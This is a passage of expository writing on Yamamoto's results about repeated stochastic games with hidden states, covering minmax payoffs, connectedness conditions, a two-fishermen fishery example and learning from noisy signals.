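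The minmax payoff needs a different argument because the players have opposing goals. Yamamoto fixes the punisher's strategy for one belief and considers how much the victim could earn against it if the true initial belief were different. Against a fixed strategy, the victim faces a one-person problem in which information again helps. Let M now be the highest payoff the victim could get across all such pairs of beliefs. If the minmax payoff is close to M at some belief that gives every state enough probability, the same averaging argument shows that it is close to M at every belief.

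Robust connectedness guarantees such a belief. It requires that, for every player and every support, either the opponent can force play to reach that support, or the player can escape from it to one that the opponent can force. It also requires that, whatever the players do, a belief that starts certain of any given state and one that starts with all states equally likely can reach the same support after some shared history. Neither form of connectedness implies the other.

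With two states that the players can move between, a game is uniformly connected in three cases:

- Signals can reveal either state.
- Signals can reveal only one state, and the players can never keep play in the other forever.
- Signals can reveal neither state, and players who know the state may lose that certainty, whatever they do.

The guessing game with alternating states fails the test because a player who knows the first state knows every later one, even though the players learn nothing from its signals. The game without a limit also fails, because play can never move from one absorbing state to another.

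Yamamoto's main example is a gulf that holds between 0 and K fish. In each period, two fishermen decide whether to fish, and each catches at most two. They see the catches but not the stock, which may also rise or fall by one at random. After a catch of two or more, the stock cannot be at K, so not every state can follow every other. But whatever the fishermen do, they may catch nothing for K periods, after which every stock level is possible, so both forms of connectedness hold.

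In a second version, an exhausted stock recovers only if both fishermen stop fishing. If they know that the gulf is empty and keep fishing, they remain certain that it is empty. The game is still uniformly connected, because they can reach this certainty from any belief. For example, if K is 3, they can first wait three periods, so that the gulf may be full. If each then catches one fish, at most two remain, even if one is added. If each catches one again, exactly two must have remained, and the gulf is now empty. Robust connectedness fails in this version, but both minmax payoffs tend to 0 from every initial belief, because each fisherman can guarantee 0 by never fishing, and the other can eventually exhaust the stock by always fishing.

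Signals do not have to reveal the state with certainty. In the guessing game, suppose the player sees a signal that is right with probability 0.7 in every period. If the player starts at 50–50 and 14 of the first 20 signals are right, the player's odds on the true sequence of states are about 879 to 1. The initial belief therefore stops mattering for patient players. Yamamoto shows that the feasible set does not depend on the initial belief for almost all signal probabilities, if the players can move between all states that are not temporary and there are at least as many signals as states. The result does not cover minmax payoffs, which still require robust connectedness or a direct calculation like the one for the fishery.
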